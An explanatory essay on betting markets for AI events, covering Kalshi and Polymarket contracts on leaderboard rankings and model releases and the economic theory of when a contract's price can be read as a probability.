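# Can betting markets on AI events give usable probabilities and restrain speculation about AI risk?

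## How does a bet on an AI event produce a probability?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. The basic contract, called an event contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. Its opposite, a No contract, pays $1 if the event does not happen by that date. Traders and journalists commonly read the price of an event contract as a probability, so they take a price of 30 cents as an implied probability of 30%.

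Sport accounts for roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, a US exchange, according to a 2026 Asterisk essay by a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a small but regular subject. On 14 August 2026, Kalshi's prices gave Anthropic's Claude a 66.2% chance of being the "best AI" at year's end, against 14.5% for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 9.4% for xAI's Grok. People had traded more than $8.7 million on that question by then, the Brazilian newspaper Lance! reported in *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026).

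### The written rules

A contract begins with written terms. Kalshi files its terms with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures markets. One early AI filing, Kalshi's *OAIGOOGLE* (2024), concerned how many points would separate the best OpenAI model from the best Google model on a public leaderboard. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* covers the simpler event of a named model holding first place on a particular day.

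Both contracts depend on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry method turns these votes into a score for each model, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. The gaps at the top are often small. In late November 2026, two Google models ranked first and second with 1,539 and 1,528 points. On the usual chess scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 52% of direct comparisons.

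The TOPMODEL terms clear up most of the ambiguity in "top". Kalshi reads the leaderboard at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on the stated date. If two models tie on rank, the higher score wins, then the larger number of votes, then the earlier release. Later corrections to the leaderboard do not count. Prices move in steps of one cent, trading stops when Kalshi reads the leaderboard, and Kalshi pays by the next day unless it opens a review.

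Kalshi also runs a version by brand, in which any Gemini model counts for Gemini. The broker Robinhood offers this version to its customers. Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026) has the same tie-breaks and uses the ranking with "style control" removed. Style control is a correction that Arena applies so that long or heavily formatted answers do not win votes on appearance alone. The leaderboard can have different leaders with and without this correction.

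### Orders and prices

Prices come from demand, not from a bookmaker, as Scientific American explains in *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. If one person will pay 30 cents for a Yes contract and another will pay 70 cents for the matching No contract, their money adds up to the $1 that one of them will eventually receive.

Suppose a trader believes that an event has a 40% chance and sees a Yes contract on sale at 30 cents. If she is right about the chance, she gains 70 cents four times in ten and loses 30 cents six times in ten. Her average gain is:

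0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 30 = 28 − 18 = 10 cents per contract

A buyer who believes the chance is *q* and pays a price *p* expects to gain *q* − *p*. Someone who thinks the chance is only 25% has a reason to buy the No contract instead, since it costs 70 cents and is worth 75 cents to him. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, says people read the price as a probability because anyone who thinks it is too low has a reason to buy and anyone who thinks it is too high has a reason to sell.

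How far one trader moves the price depends on the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. In this invented example the highest offer to buy is 28 cents, and sellers are asking the following:

| Price asked for Yes | Contracts on offer |
|---|---|
| 30 cents | 200 |
| 32 cents | 300 |
| 35 cents | 500 |
| 39 cents | 400 |
| 41 cents | 1,000 |

The trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance has a reason to buy every contract offered at 39 cents or less. She can buy 1,400 contracts for $487, and by her estimate they are worth $560. She stops at 41 cents because she would expect to lose money at that price. If she then leaves an offer to buy more at 38 cents, the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers will have risen from 29 cents to 39.5, close to her own estimate.

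If 50,000 contracts had been on sale at 30 cents, the same purchase would not have moved the price. A market's liquidity is the amount traders can buy or sell without moving the price, and a market with little liquidity is called thin. In a thin market, a few hundred dollars can shift the implied probability by ten percentage points.

A contract therefore usually has two prices at any moment, and the single percentage on the screen summarizes them. In early November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered contracts on the company's value at its stock market debut. For the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, a Yes contract cost 68.3 cents and a No contract 37.3 cents, so anyone who bought both would have paid $1.056 for a guaranteed $1. Buying No at 37.3 cents amounts to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, and Polymarket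 displayed 65.5%, the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. A range of 63% to 68% would have been more exact, but it still leaves out fees, the wait for payment and the other conditions that a price must meet before it can serve as a probability.

### A piece of news

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025. *Worth Knowing*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted at the time that the model ranked first in every category on the LMArena leaderboard. On Kalshi's August brand contract, Google's Gemini was priced at around 40 cents.

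*Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025), a Wall Street Journal article republished under that title by the Hindustan Times, describes a bet by Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader. He thought other people were misreading the leaderboard and put $4,500 on Gemini. Other traders came to agree with him within hours, and he sold at 87 cents a contract. The article puts his winnings at $10,000, but by its own prices that is roughly the total he received for about 11,000 contracts, including his original stake. His profit would be a little over $5,000.

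The others had most likely misread the style setting. Polymarket's contract for the same month, which Accrue reproduces in *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, also specified the ranking with style control off. A person who opened the leaderboard in its ordinary form would have seen GPT-5 on top. If so, McCoy's advantage was knowing which table would decide the contract, and he did not need to judge the two models better than the others did.

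News can also move a price for no lasting reason. In the same days, Elon Musk posted repeatedly on social media that his company's Grok was superior, and the price of a bet on Grok rose more than 500% within hours, then fell nearly all the way back. The implied probability that afternoon reflected traders' reaction to the posts.

### Resolution and payment

Resolution is the decision, under the written rules, on whether the event happened and who receives the money. At Kalshi, an internal team checks the source named in the rules, and a committee takes the ambiguous cases. Polymarket uses an outside system called UMA. As Kota describes it, somebody posts the claimed outcome with a deposit, and the claim stands if nobody disputes it within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days. People dispute about 1.5% of claims. Holders of UMA's digital token then vote on the disputed claims,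 which takes another two to four days, and those who vote wrongly lose part of their holding.

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports that, for August 2025, Kalshi's named-model contract settled on gemini-2.5-pro and Polymarket's company contract settled on Google. A Gemini contract held to the end of the month was therefore worth $1. By selling at 87 cents, McCoy gave up the last 13 cents but avoided the risk that another release would overtake Gemini before then.

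Similar contracts sometimes settle differently. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, while every Kalshi contract settled as No because none of the three models Kalshi had listed finished first. The two venues also check the leaderboard two hours apart and break ties differently. Under Polymarket's rules for August 2025, a tie between Google and xAI would have gone to Google because it comes first alphabetically.

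With release dates too, the implied probability is for the event defined in the contract's rules, which may be narrower than the event in a headline. Struct's *will gpt 6 be released by september 30 2026* gives the terms of a contract on whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by 30 September 2026. The contract required access for the general public. An open waiting list was enough, but a closed trial was not, and a model with a name like GPT-5.5 did not count. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra that September, as Qazinform reported in *OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), but an announcement alone would not satisfy such terms. Richard Borghesi, who researches prediction markets at the University of South Florida, told Scientific American that a price may reflect little more than short-term sentiment or the wording of a contract.

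### Three kinds of venue

Press reports tend to call any site with percentages on it a "market". There are three kinds, and they produce their numbers differently.

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money markets, so traders can lose what they put in. Someone who knows more than the others can earn a living by trading, as McCoy apparently does.

Manifold is a play-money market, where users trade in a currency that the site issues. Prices still move with buying and selling, but traders who are wrong lose only standing on the site. Users can also write their own questions, which Kalshi and Polymarket do not allow, so Manifold can host contracts on distant or unusual AI events that a commercial exchange would have little reason to list.

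Metaculus is a forecasting platform without betting. Users enter probabilities, and the site combines them into one figure and later scores each user against the outcome. Users don't trade with each other, so there is no market price. Even specialists blur this distinction. Kota, for example, names Metaculus alongside Polymarket and Kalshi in a passage about traded contracts. The distinction matters especially for AI because many of the best-known forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive come from Metaculus, where no one has bet money on them.

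### Calibration and the Brier score

It takes many forecasts to test whether a market's probabilities are good, because a single outcome is weak evidence. Gemini's victory does not prove that 40 cents was the wrong price, since events with a 40% chance happen often. Prices are well calibrated if events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time, those at 20% about 20% of the time, and so on.

Calibration alone is a modest achievement. If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and of no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that separate the events that happen from those that do not. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

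- Forecast 70%, and the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- Forecast 70%, and the event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

The final score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Ten forecasts of 70%, of which seven come true, average 0.21.

The error is squared so that forecasters do best by stating what they believe. A person who believes the chance is *q* but states *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Overstating or understating the chance makes the expected score worse, so a forecasting platform can reward honest answers without any betting.

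A market's score also depends on when its price is recorded. A price on the last afternoon is nearly always close to the outcome, because by then the answer is nearly public. The Asterisk essay uses the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. A good score at 7 days is no evidence of skill at 90 days, let alone over the ten or twenty years that people argue about for AI risk.

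### Origins of the idea

The theory comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices can combine the local and often unspoken knowledge people have about their own circumstances, which no central planner could fully gather. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to learn why it is scarce.

The Hindustan Times article describes Rishab Jain, a Harvard undergraduate who searches Google's apps and public code for signs of an unreleased Gemini model, then trades AI contracts based on what he finds. Other people can see the price move without doing that work, but they cannot tell from the price alone whether the buyer was someone like Jain or an amateur acting on what another trader in the article called "mostly instinct and 10 minutes of research".

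Around 1990 Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, proposed that people bet on disputed scientific claims. A contract would pay out once the dispute was settled, and until then its price would show where informed opinion stood. Hanson also thought betting would improve the debate. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other prominent scholars published a statement supporting prediction markets, which they believed could "substantially improve public and private decision-making".

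This history has raised two hopes for betting on AI. The first is that bets will yield a usable probability, a figure that a company, a regulator or a member of the public could reasonably act on. It would have to be reliable both for questions about next month's leading model and for much larger events, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The second is that this figure, or the stake behind it, will restrain loose claims about what AI will do. The Asterisk essay gives an example from outside AI. In June 2025 many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of a US strike on Iran's nuclear programme, while prediction markets gave it a 58% chance of happening that week, and the bombers were on their way. One case proves little about accuracy, but it shows the kind of comparison between markets and experts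 that supporters have in mind.

Disciplining speculation means making claims about the future more careful, either by penalizing people for being wrong or by publishing a number against which others can check their claims. The penalty falls on people who bet or who stake their reputation on a recorded forecast. The public number can also affect people who never bet. For example, a commentator who calls an event almost certain while its contract trades at 20 cents has a large gap to explain. With more discipline, people would state an event, a date and a probability where before they gave only a warning or an assurance, though their claims could still turn out to be false. This applies equally to alarming claims, such as a prediction of catastrophe within five years, and to reassuring ones, such as a promise that AGI is decades away.

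## When can a price be read as a probability?

People can read a price of 30 cents as a summary of what traders believe or as a forecast of the event itself. Researchers can test the forecast once enough similar contracts have settled, as many monthly contracts on the leading AI model have, but not when it concerns a single event many years away, such as the arrival of AGI. Anyone using a price on that kind of event has to know how traders' beliefs turn into prices and what else affects those prices.

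The gap between a trader's belief and the price explains which side she takes, but not how much she stakes, and the price depends on both.

### Disagreement

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004; published in *Economics Letters* in 2006), the economist Charles Manski asked what logical basis there was for calling a price a probability. He starts with a simple case in which each trader has a fixed budget, is too small to move the price, and is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average winnings, not the risk of losing. Such a trader bets her whole budget on Yes if the probability she assigns to the event is above the price, and on No if it is below.

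Suppose there are 100 of them with $100 each, and Yes costs 30 cents. A budget of $100 buys 333 Yes contracts or 143 No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so the market balances when 30 people buy Yes and 70 buy No, which gives 10,000 contracts on each side. With more than 30 Yes buyers, the demand for Yes would exceed the supply and the price would go up. If *p* is the price of Yes and *s* is the share of traders who buy it, the general condition is:

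*s* / *p* = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *p*), which gives *s* = *p*

The price equals the share of traders whose belief is higher than the price. At 30 cents, 30% of traders think the chance is above 30% and 70% think it is below. The price shows nothing about how far above or below they are, so the average belief can vary a great deal:

- Lowest average: 70% of traders think the event is impossible, and 30% put it just above 30%. The average is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
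- Highest average: 70% of traders put the chance just below 30%, and 30% are certain the event will happen. The average is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51.

On Manski's assumptions, a price of *p* is compatible with any average belief among traders between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². For a price of 30 cents (*p* = 0.3), that range is 9% to 51%. Manski's example was a contract on Saddam Hussein's removal by June 2003, which traded at 75 cents in October 2002. On the same assumptions, the traders' average belief was between 56% and 94%.

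Manski concluded that prices near zero or one are very informative about the average belief, which is true in percentage points, because the interval is 50 points wide at a price of 50 cents and only 9.5 points wide at 5 cents. In proportion, however, the interval is wider at low prices. At 5 cents, the average belief could be as low as 0.25% or as high as 9.75%, which is 39 times as much. For a contract on a catastrophe, a reader would usually care more about the proportion.

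The problem remains even if traders learn from the price. A trader who moves her belief part of the way towards the price is still on the same side of it, so she makes the same bet and the price does not change. Manski warned that his formula is fragile. For instance, if richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price reflects the share of dollars rather than the share of people. He suggested asking informed people for their probabilities directly and rewarding them with a scoring rule, which is close to what Metaculus does.

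### The Kelly rule

Manski's traders are reckless because they bet everything they have. A trader who does this on a 40% chance is ruined six times in ten. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, is more cautious. It tells a bettor to choose the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. On a logarithmic scale, halving her money is as bad as doubling it is good, and losing all of it is infinitely bad, so she never risks everything unless she is certain. Over a long series of bets, a Kelly bettor almost surely ends up richer than an otherwise identical bettor who follows a different rule.

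Take a trader with wealth *w* and belief *q* who buys *x* Yes contracts at price *p*. She will have *w* + *x*(1 − *p*) if the event happens and *w* − *xp* if it does not. She chooses *x* to maximize:

*q* ln(*w* + *x*(1 − *p*)) + (1 − *q*) ln(*w* − *xp*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives:

*x* = *w*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

A negative *x* means she buys No. If she has $1,000, thinks the event is 40% likely and the price is 30 cents, she buys 476 contracts for $143, whereas one of Manski's traders would spend the full $1,000.

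Her demand is proportional to her wealth and to the distance between her belief and the price. The market balances when the demands of all traders add up to zero. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for everybody, it drops out, and what remains is:

Σ *w*(*q* − *p*) = 0, which gives *p* = Σ *wq* / Σ *w*

The price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves this and follows it through a series of bets.

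The weighting matters when traders have unequal amounts of money. If a trader with $9,000 believes the chance is 20% and a trader with $1,000 believes it is 80%, the price is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 cents, while the simple average of their beliefs is 50%.

Whether the weighting improves the forecast depends on how the rich traders got rich. When an event happens, each Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by *q*/*p*. In the example, the smaller trader's $1,000 grows to $3,077 and the larger trader's $9,000 shrinks to $6,923. If they bet again on a similar event with the same beliefs, the price will be 38 cents. Money moves towards the people whose forecasts were better, in exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule gives for updating a belief on new evidence. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors with equal starting wealth and randomly chosen beliefs that never changed. Over 150 rounds,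 the price still closely followed the observed frequency of the event.

This mechanism needs repeated bets on the same kind of question. The company with the leading AI model changes often enough for good forecasters of that question to build up capital and bad ones to lose theirs. AGI will arrive once at most, so the people with the most money to bet on it will have earned that money some other way.

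Many professional gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a gambler behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies between her own and the market price. The price is still an average of traders' beliefs, but confident traders count for more than hesitant ones with the same wealth.

### How far apart are price and average belief?

In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) reply to Manski, accepting his arithmetic but rejecting his assumptions about how traders behave. Manski had described his assumptions as possibly a best case for prediction markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call them the worst case, because a risk-neutral trader bets everything however small her advantage, while a cautious one bets little when her belief is close to the price and more when it is further away.

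In calculations for traders with different degrees of caution, the price was usually within one percentage point of the average belief when beliefs were spread evenly over a range of ten points. The gap was larger for risk-neutral traders, for more widely spread beliefs, and for prices near zero or one dollar. It was generally very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also looked for evidence outside their model. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated that an average belief between 54% and 59% would fit both numbers, depending on the assumptions, with the highest estimates coming from the assumption that traders bet everything. A second test used a football contest in which an average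 of 1,320 players per game stated their probabilities. Market prices for the same games were close to the players' average. The contest is decent evidence, although the players were not the people trading in the market, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz had first removed the roughly 40% of players who often answered 0% or 100%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz's conclusion probably holds for a contract on next month's leading AI model, because traders all look at the same leaderboard and are unlikely to disagree widely. Traders may disagree much more about AGI or an AI catastrophe, with one group thinking the event very unlikely and another thinking it about as likely as not. Wolfers and Zitzewitz say in a footnote that their result may fail when beliefs are very dispersed, especially when they form two clusters.

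An invented crowd shows how badly it can fail. Of 100 equally rich traders, 60 believe that an event has a 2% chance and 40 believe it has a 50% chance. The price depends on how they stake:

| How each trader stakes | What the price equals | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of contracts as everyone else | The median belief | 2 cents |
| An amount that does not depend on her wealth (exponential utility) | The geometric mean of the odds | 9 cents |
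| The Kelly amount | The mean belief | 21 cents |
| Her whole budget | The share of traders whose belief is above the price | 40 cents |

The second row follows from a result in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022), which studies what a price converges to when traders have different attitudes to risk. The beliefs are the same in every row, but the highest price is 20 times the lowest.

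Nobody knows which row best describes a real market. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied over 300,000 prices on Kalshi in *Makers and Takers* and report that the median trade was worth $35 and the average $100. They think people who bet such sums are very unlikely to be following the Kelly rule, and in their own model everyone trades one contract of a standard size.

*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, replies that Manski's objection matters little, because supporters of prediction markets claim that prices predict well, not that they equal the average belief, and because Manski did not offer a method that predicts better. This is a fair answer where a market has a track record. Markets on events that have never happened have no such record, so readers have to rely mostly on the theory of how beliefs become prices.

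### Contracts that pay in bad times

Even if all traders agree on an event's probability, they may trade at a price that differs from it. People buy fire insurance knowing that the premium is more than the average payout, because the money would arrive when they had lost their home and needed it most. Traders can likewise pay more than the average payout for an event contract if it would pay them when they most needed money.

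Consider a programmer who will earn $100,000 next year, or $50,000 if AI takes over much of her work. She believes the chance of this is 10%. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, as it is under the logarithmic scale of the Kelly rule, a dollar is worth twice as much to her in the bad year. Buying a single Yes contract at price *p* gains her 1 − *p* in the bad year and costs her *p* in the good one, so she breaks even when:

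0.10 × 2 × (1 − *p*) = 0.90 × *p*, which gives *p* = 0.18

She would pay up to 18 cents for a contract that she thinks has a 10% chance of paying $1. The extra 8 cents is a risk premium.

The programmer could buy the contract from an investor in AI companies who would become twice as rich in the same event, so that a dollar would then be worth half as much to him. His break-even price is about 5 cents. Both expect to benefit from trading at any price between 5 and 18 cents, even though they agree that the chance is exactly 10%. The price will be above 10 cents if most of the money in the market belongs to people in the programmer's position, and below 10 cents if most of it belongs to people like the investor.

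People whose income has nothing to do with AI would also be glad to sell at 18 cents, and enough of them would push the price back towards 10. So the premium should be small for events that affect only a few people, such as the decline of one profession. It should be larger for events that would make nearly everyone poorer, because hardly anyone would be left to sell the insurance. Contracts on human extinction are the extreme case, since nobody could spend the winnings.

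Financial economists have long distinguished an event's actual probability from the probability implied by market prices. In *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, Meister (2024) calls these "real probabilities" and "market probabilities". The latter include investors' dislike of risk, and Meister describes equating prediction market prices with probabilities as popular but incorrect. Wolfers and Zitzewitz left this problem out of their model by assuming that the event affects traders' wealth only through the bet.

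In the AI contracts that people trade most often, the premium is probably negligible. Whether Gemini or Claude leads a ranking on the last day of the month makes little difference to most people's income, and a typical trade of $35 provides little insurance. But in a large, liquid market on mass unemployment from AI, prices could be consistently higher than the event's probability even if every trader were well informed.

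### Money tied up for years

A buyer pays for an event contract today and, if she wins, receives the $1 when the contract settles. Her money could have earned interest elsewhere in the meantime. The discount factor, *d*, is the value today of $1 paid for certain at a later date. At 4% interest, *d* is about 0.96 for one year and 0.676 for ten.

Suppose a risk-neutral trader believes that the chance is *q* and intends to hold the contract until it settles. A Yes contract is worth *qd* to her today, so she buys Yes only if it costs less than *qd*. A No contract is worth (1 − *q*)*d*. When Yes trades at *p*, No costs 1 − *p*, so she buys No only if:

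1 − *p* < (1 − *q*)*d*, which means *p* > 1 − (1 − *q*)*d*

Between these limits she does nothing. For a belief of 1%, ten years and 4% interest, they are:

- Lower limit: 0.01 × 0.676 = 0.007, or 0.7 cents
- Upper limit: 1 − 0.99 × 0.676 = 0.331, or 33 cents

If the Yes contract trades at 25 cents, 25 times what she thinks it is worth, she still has no reason to bet against it. A No contract would cost her 75 cents and almost certainly pay $1 in ten years, but the same 75 cents in a savings account at 4% would grow to $1.11.

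The range between the two limits is always 1 − *d* wide, whatever the trader believes. It grows with the length of the contract:

| Time until the contract settles | Prices that a trader with a belief of 1% leaves alone |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 to 1.3 cents |
| 1 year | 1.0 to 4.8 cents |
| 3 years | 0.9 to 12 cents |
| 5 years | 0.8 to 19 cents |
| 10 years | 0.7 to 33 cents |
| 20 years | 0.5 to 55 cents |

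A few enthusiasts can therefore set the price of a long contract. If one wealthy person puts the chance of an event at 50% and everyone else puts it at 1%, she will pay up to 34 cents for a ten-year Yes contract, and the others will sell to her only above 33 cents. The contract then trades at 33 or 34 cents, and a newspaper may report this as a one-in-three chance.

Some traders plan to sell before the market resolves. A person who buys No at 70 cents and sells it at 75 a year later earns 7%, which is more than a bank would pay. But she earns it only if other people have changed their minds by then, or expect that others will. She is betting on what traders will think next year, which gives her no reason to push the price of Yes all the way down to 1 cent.

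The calculation uses 4% because that is roughly the annual return a cautious saver might expect. Someone who thinks AI will make share prices rise sharply would expect to earn more elsewhere. If she expects 8% a year, the upper limit for the ten-year contract rises from 33 to 54 cents. Metaculus forecasts do not have this problem because users stake no money.

### Which venues pay interest?

A venue can shrink the range by paying interest on the money traders have staked. Kalshi does this for all prediction contracts. It currently pays US customers 3.5% a year on cash and open positions if their average monthly balance is at least $250. The rate was 4.05% when Kalshi introduced the scheme.

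The effect on a ten-year contract would be large. Kalshi calculates the interest from the current market value of a position. If a contract keeps roughly the price *c* that the buyer paid, she receives 0.035*c* a year. Ten such payments are worth about 0.28*c* today at 4% interest, so the contract really costs her 0.72*c*. A trader with a belief of 1% now buys No whenever:

0.72*c* < 0.99 × 0.676, which means that *c* is below about 93 cents

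That corresponds to a Yes price above 6.6 cents. With interest, the range of uncorrected prices narrows from 0.7–33 cents to 0.9–6.6 cents. If the venue paid the full 4% that she could earn elsewhere, the range would shrink to a single price, 1 cent.

But Kalshi can change its rate at any time, so a trader cannot count on 3.5% for ten years. If she expects the payments to stop after a year or two, her upper limit will be much closer to 33 cents.

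Polymarket has offered a 4% "holding reward" on selected contracts, with the stated aim of keeping long-term prices accurate. Its documentation lists 13 eligible contracts, though the list dates from before the US midterm elections of November 2026. All are political, such as the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin will leave office before 2027, and none concerns AI. Under that list, a person who bets against an unlikely AI event on Polymarket earns nothing while waiting, so the table above applies in full.

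### Prices below about five cents

Interest matters less for contracts that settle within a few weeks. Other distortions remain at any length, and they are worst for cheap contracts.

**Fees.** Exchanges commonly distinguish between makers, who post an offer and wait, and takers, who accept an existing offer. In a 2022 filing, Kalshi gave its trading fee as 0.07 × *p* × (1 − *p*) per contract, where *p* is the price in dollars, with the total rounded up to the next cent. For a contract at 50 cents, this is 1.75 cents, or 3.5% of the price. At 5 cents, it is a third of a cent, or nearly 7% of the price, but rounding means that someone who buys a single contract pays a full cent. Polymarket uses the same formula for takers, with a rate of 0.05 for technology contracts, up from 0.04 under the rules that applied until 20 November 2026.

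Flat fees have a greater effect. According to InGame, which compared US venues in late August 2026, Robinhood charged 2 cents per contract. Suppose a Robinhood customer believes an event has a 1% chance of happening. A No contract is worth 99 cents to her, so with the fee she will buy it only for less than 97 cents. She therefore has no reason to correct a Yes price of 2 or 3 cents, even if the contract settles tomorrow.

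**Price steps.** On a market that moves in whole cents, Yes cannot trade below 1 cent, so an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance looks at least ten times as likely as it is. At 5 cents, a one-cent move changes the implied probability by a fifth. Kalshi now sets the steps separately for each market. Some markets have finer steps throughout, and many have them only below 10 cents and above 90, where a small change in price is a large relative change in the probability of one outcome. A reader who sees "1%" should check whether the market allows a lower price.

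Many betting markets have a **favourite-longshot bias**, meaning that bets on unlikely outcomes cost too much and bets on likely ones cost too little. Bürgi and colleagues found this bias on Kalshi, where buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. Economists have several explanations, and more than one may be right.

One follows from Manski's model, and the economist Mukhtar Ali had already applied it to horse races in 1977. It needs no mistakes by anybody. Suppose that beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, with an average of 10%, and that everyone bets her whole budget. The price must equal the share of traders whose belief is above it:

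(0.20 − *p*) / 0.20 = *p*, which gives *p* = 0.167

The price is nearly 17 cents, although the average belief is 10%. Betting against the longshot costs 83 cents per No contract, so the sceptics run out of money before they can bring the price down. Cautious traders do not produce this result. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's calculations, traders who were more cautious than Kelly bettors pushed the prices of longshots slightly too low.

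Another explanation is that people overrate small chances. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which makers and takers disagree, takers pay fees, and the average belief lies a little closer to 50% than the truth does. They tried many combinations of values and found that beliefs had to be shifted by between 6% and 12% of the distance to 50% for the model to fit Kalshi's prices well. With a shift of 9%, in the middle of that range, traders believe on average that an event with a true chance of 1% has a chance of:

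1 + 0.09 × (50 − 1) = 5.4%

Without any such shift, the model wrongly predicted that makers would earn their best returns on cheap contracts, whereas on Kalshi they lost money on them. The shift is modest and would be hard to see near the middle of the scale, where a true 40% becomes 40.9%, but at the bottom it multiplies the probability several times.

A third explanation is the delay in payment. Bürgi and colleagues cite Page and Clemen's finding that longshots on Intrade, an earlier prediction market, were overpriced in contracts far from closing but not in those about to close. Delay cannot explain the bias that Bürgi and colleagues found on Kalshi, because they looked only at the last ten days of each contract.

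Professional traders have not removed the bias by buying the underpriced favourites, even though makers on Kalshi who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average. Bürgi and colleagues suggest this is because the markets are too small to attract much capital, returns on single contracts vary too much (their standard deviation was 33%), and traders may not have known about the pattern.

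These distortions can add up even when traders make no mistakes. Suppose a contract on an unlikely AI event settles in one year on Polymarket, with no interest on the stakes and a taker's fee at the rate of 0.05. If every trader believes the chance is 1%, none of them has a reason to accept an offer on either side while the Yes price is between about 0.9 and 5 cents. A price of 4 cents could therefore mean that traders see a 4% chance, or that they see a 1% chance and have nothing to gain by betting against the higher price.

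## Which AI events do people bet on?

Most of the money bet on AI goes into contracts that settle within weeks, so the cost of waiting for payment hardly affects these bets. The largest series of contracts is on which company has the best AI model at the end of each month. Polymarket reported about $202 million of trading on it between August 2025 and October 2026, according to DeFi Rate's figures. Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027 had drawn $78,330 by 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026).

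Even the popular AI contracts attract a small share of the money bet. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyses 586 million purchases on Polymarket from November 2022 to March 2026. Buyers paid $23.67 billion, of which $260 million, or 1.1%, went into technology. Sport took 37%, politics 28.5% and cryptocurrency 25%. The technology category covers other subjects besides AI, and some contracts on AI companies probably sit under finance, so 1.1% is only a rough guide to AI's share. The 4,308 technology markets averaged about $60,000 each, compared with about $225,000 for political markets.

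Polymarket's contracts on the best AI model drew $4.2 million in October 2026, down from a peak of $36.3 million in December 2025. By comparison, people had bet more than $1.48 billion on the US midterm elections by the afternoon of election day, 3 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026). The Texas Senate race alone had drawn nearly $67 million.

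These totals are not all comparable. DeFi Rate counts each Kalshi contract at its face value of $1, so 1,000 contracts bought at 2 cents each add $1,000 to the volume, although the buyers paid only $20. The Asterisk essay counted only $25 million of bets on which laboratory would lead, less than Polymarket reported for January 2026 alone. The essay excluded categories of markets that its author considered useless, which may explain part of the difference.

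### Model rankings

Polymarket's monthly contract pays on the company whose model ranks first on Arena's text leaderboard. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* that on 13 October 2026 the prices for that month were 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic, 3.5% for Meta and less than 1% for OpenAI. Google won, and on 24 November its November contract stood at 97.25%. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi had together put about $1.95 million into the November contracts by then.

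Kalshi also relies heavily on Arena. Besides the two contracts described earlier, it filed terms for *TOPAI*, on the leaderboard's rankings, and *AISPIKE*, on its scores. All four depend on Arena's user votes. According to the Asterisk essay, AI experts do not regard these votes as a credible measure of quality, and a firm choosing a supplier or an official writing AI rules would probably not learn much from a contract that covers a single week.

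A test with right and wrong answers can rank models differently. Kalshi has a contract on which company's model will have the highest coding average on LiveBench at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. LiveBench scores models on writing and completing code, and its operators regularly rewrite the questions so models cannot succeed by memorizing answers. In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first with 85.99 points, and OpenAI had four of the top six models, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026).

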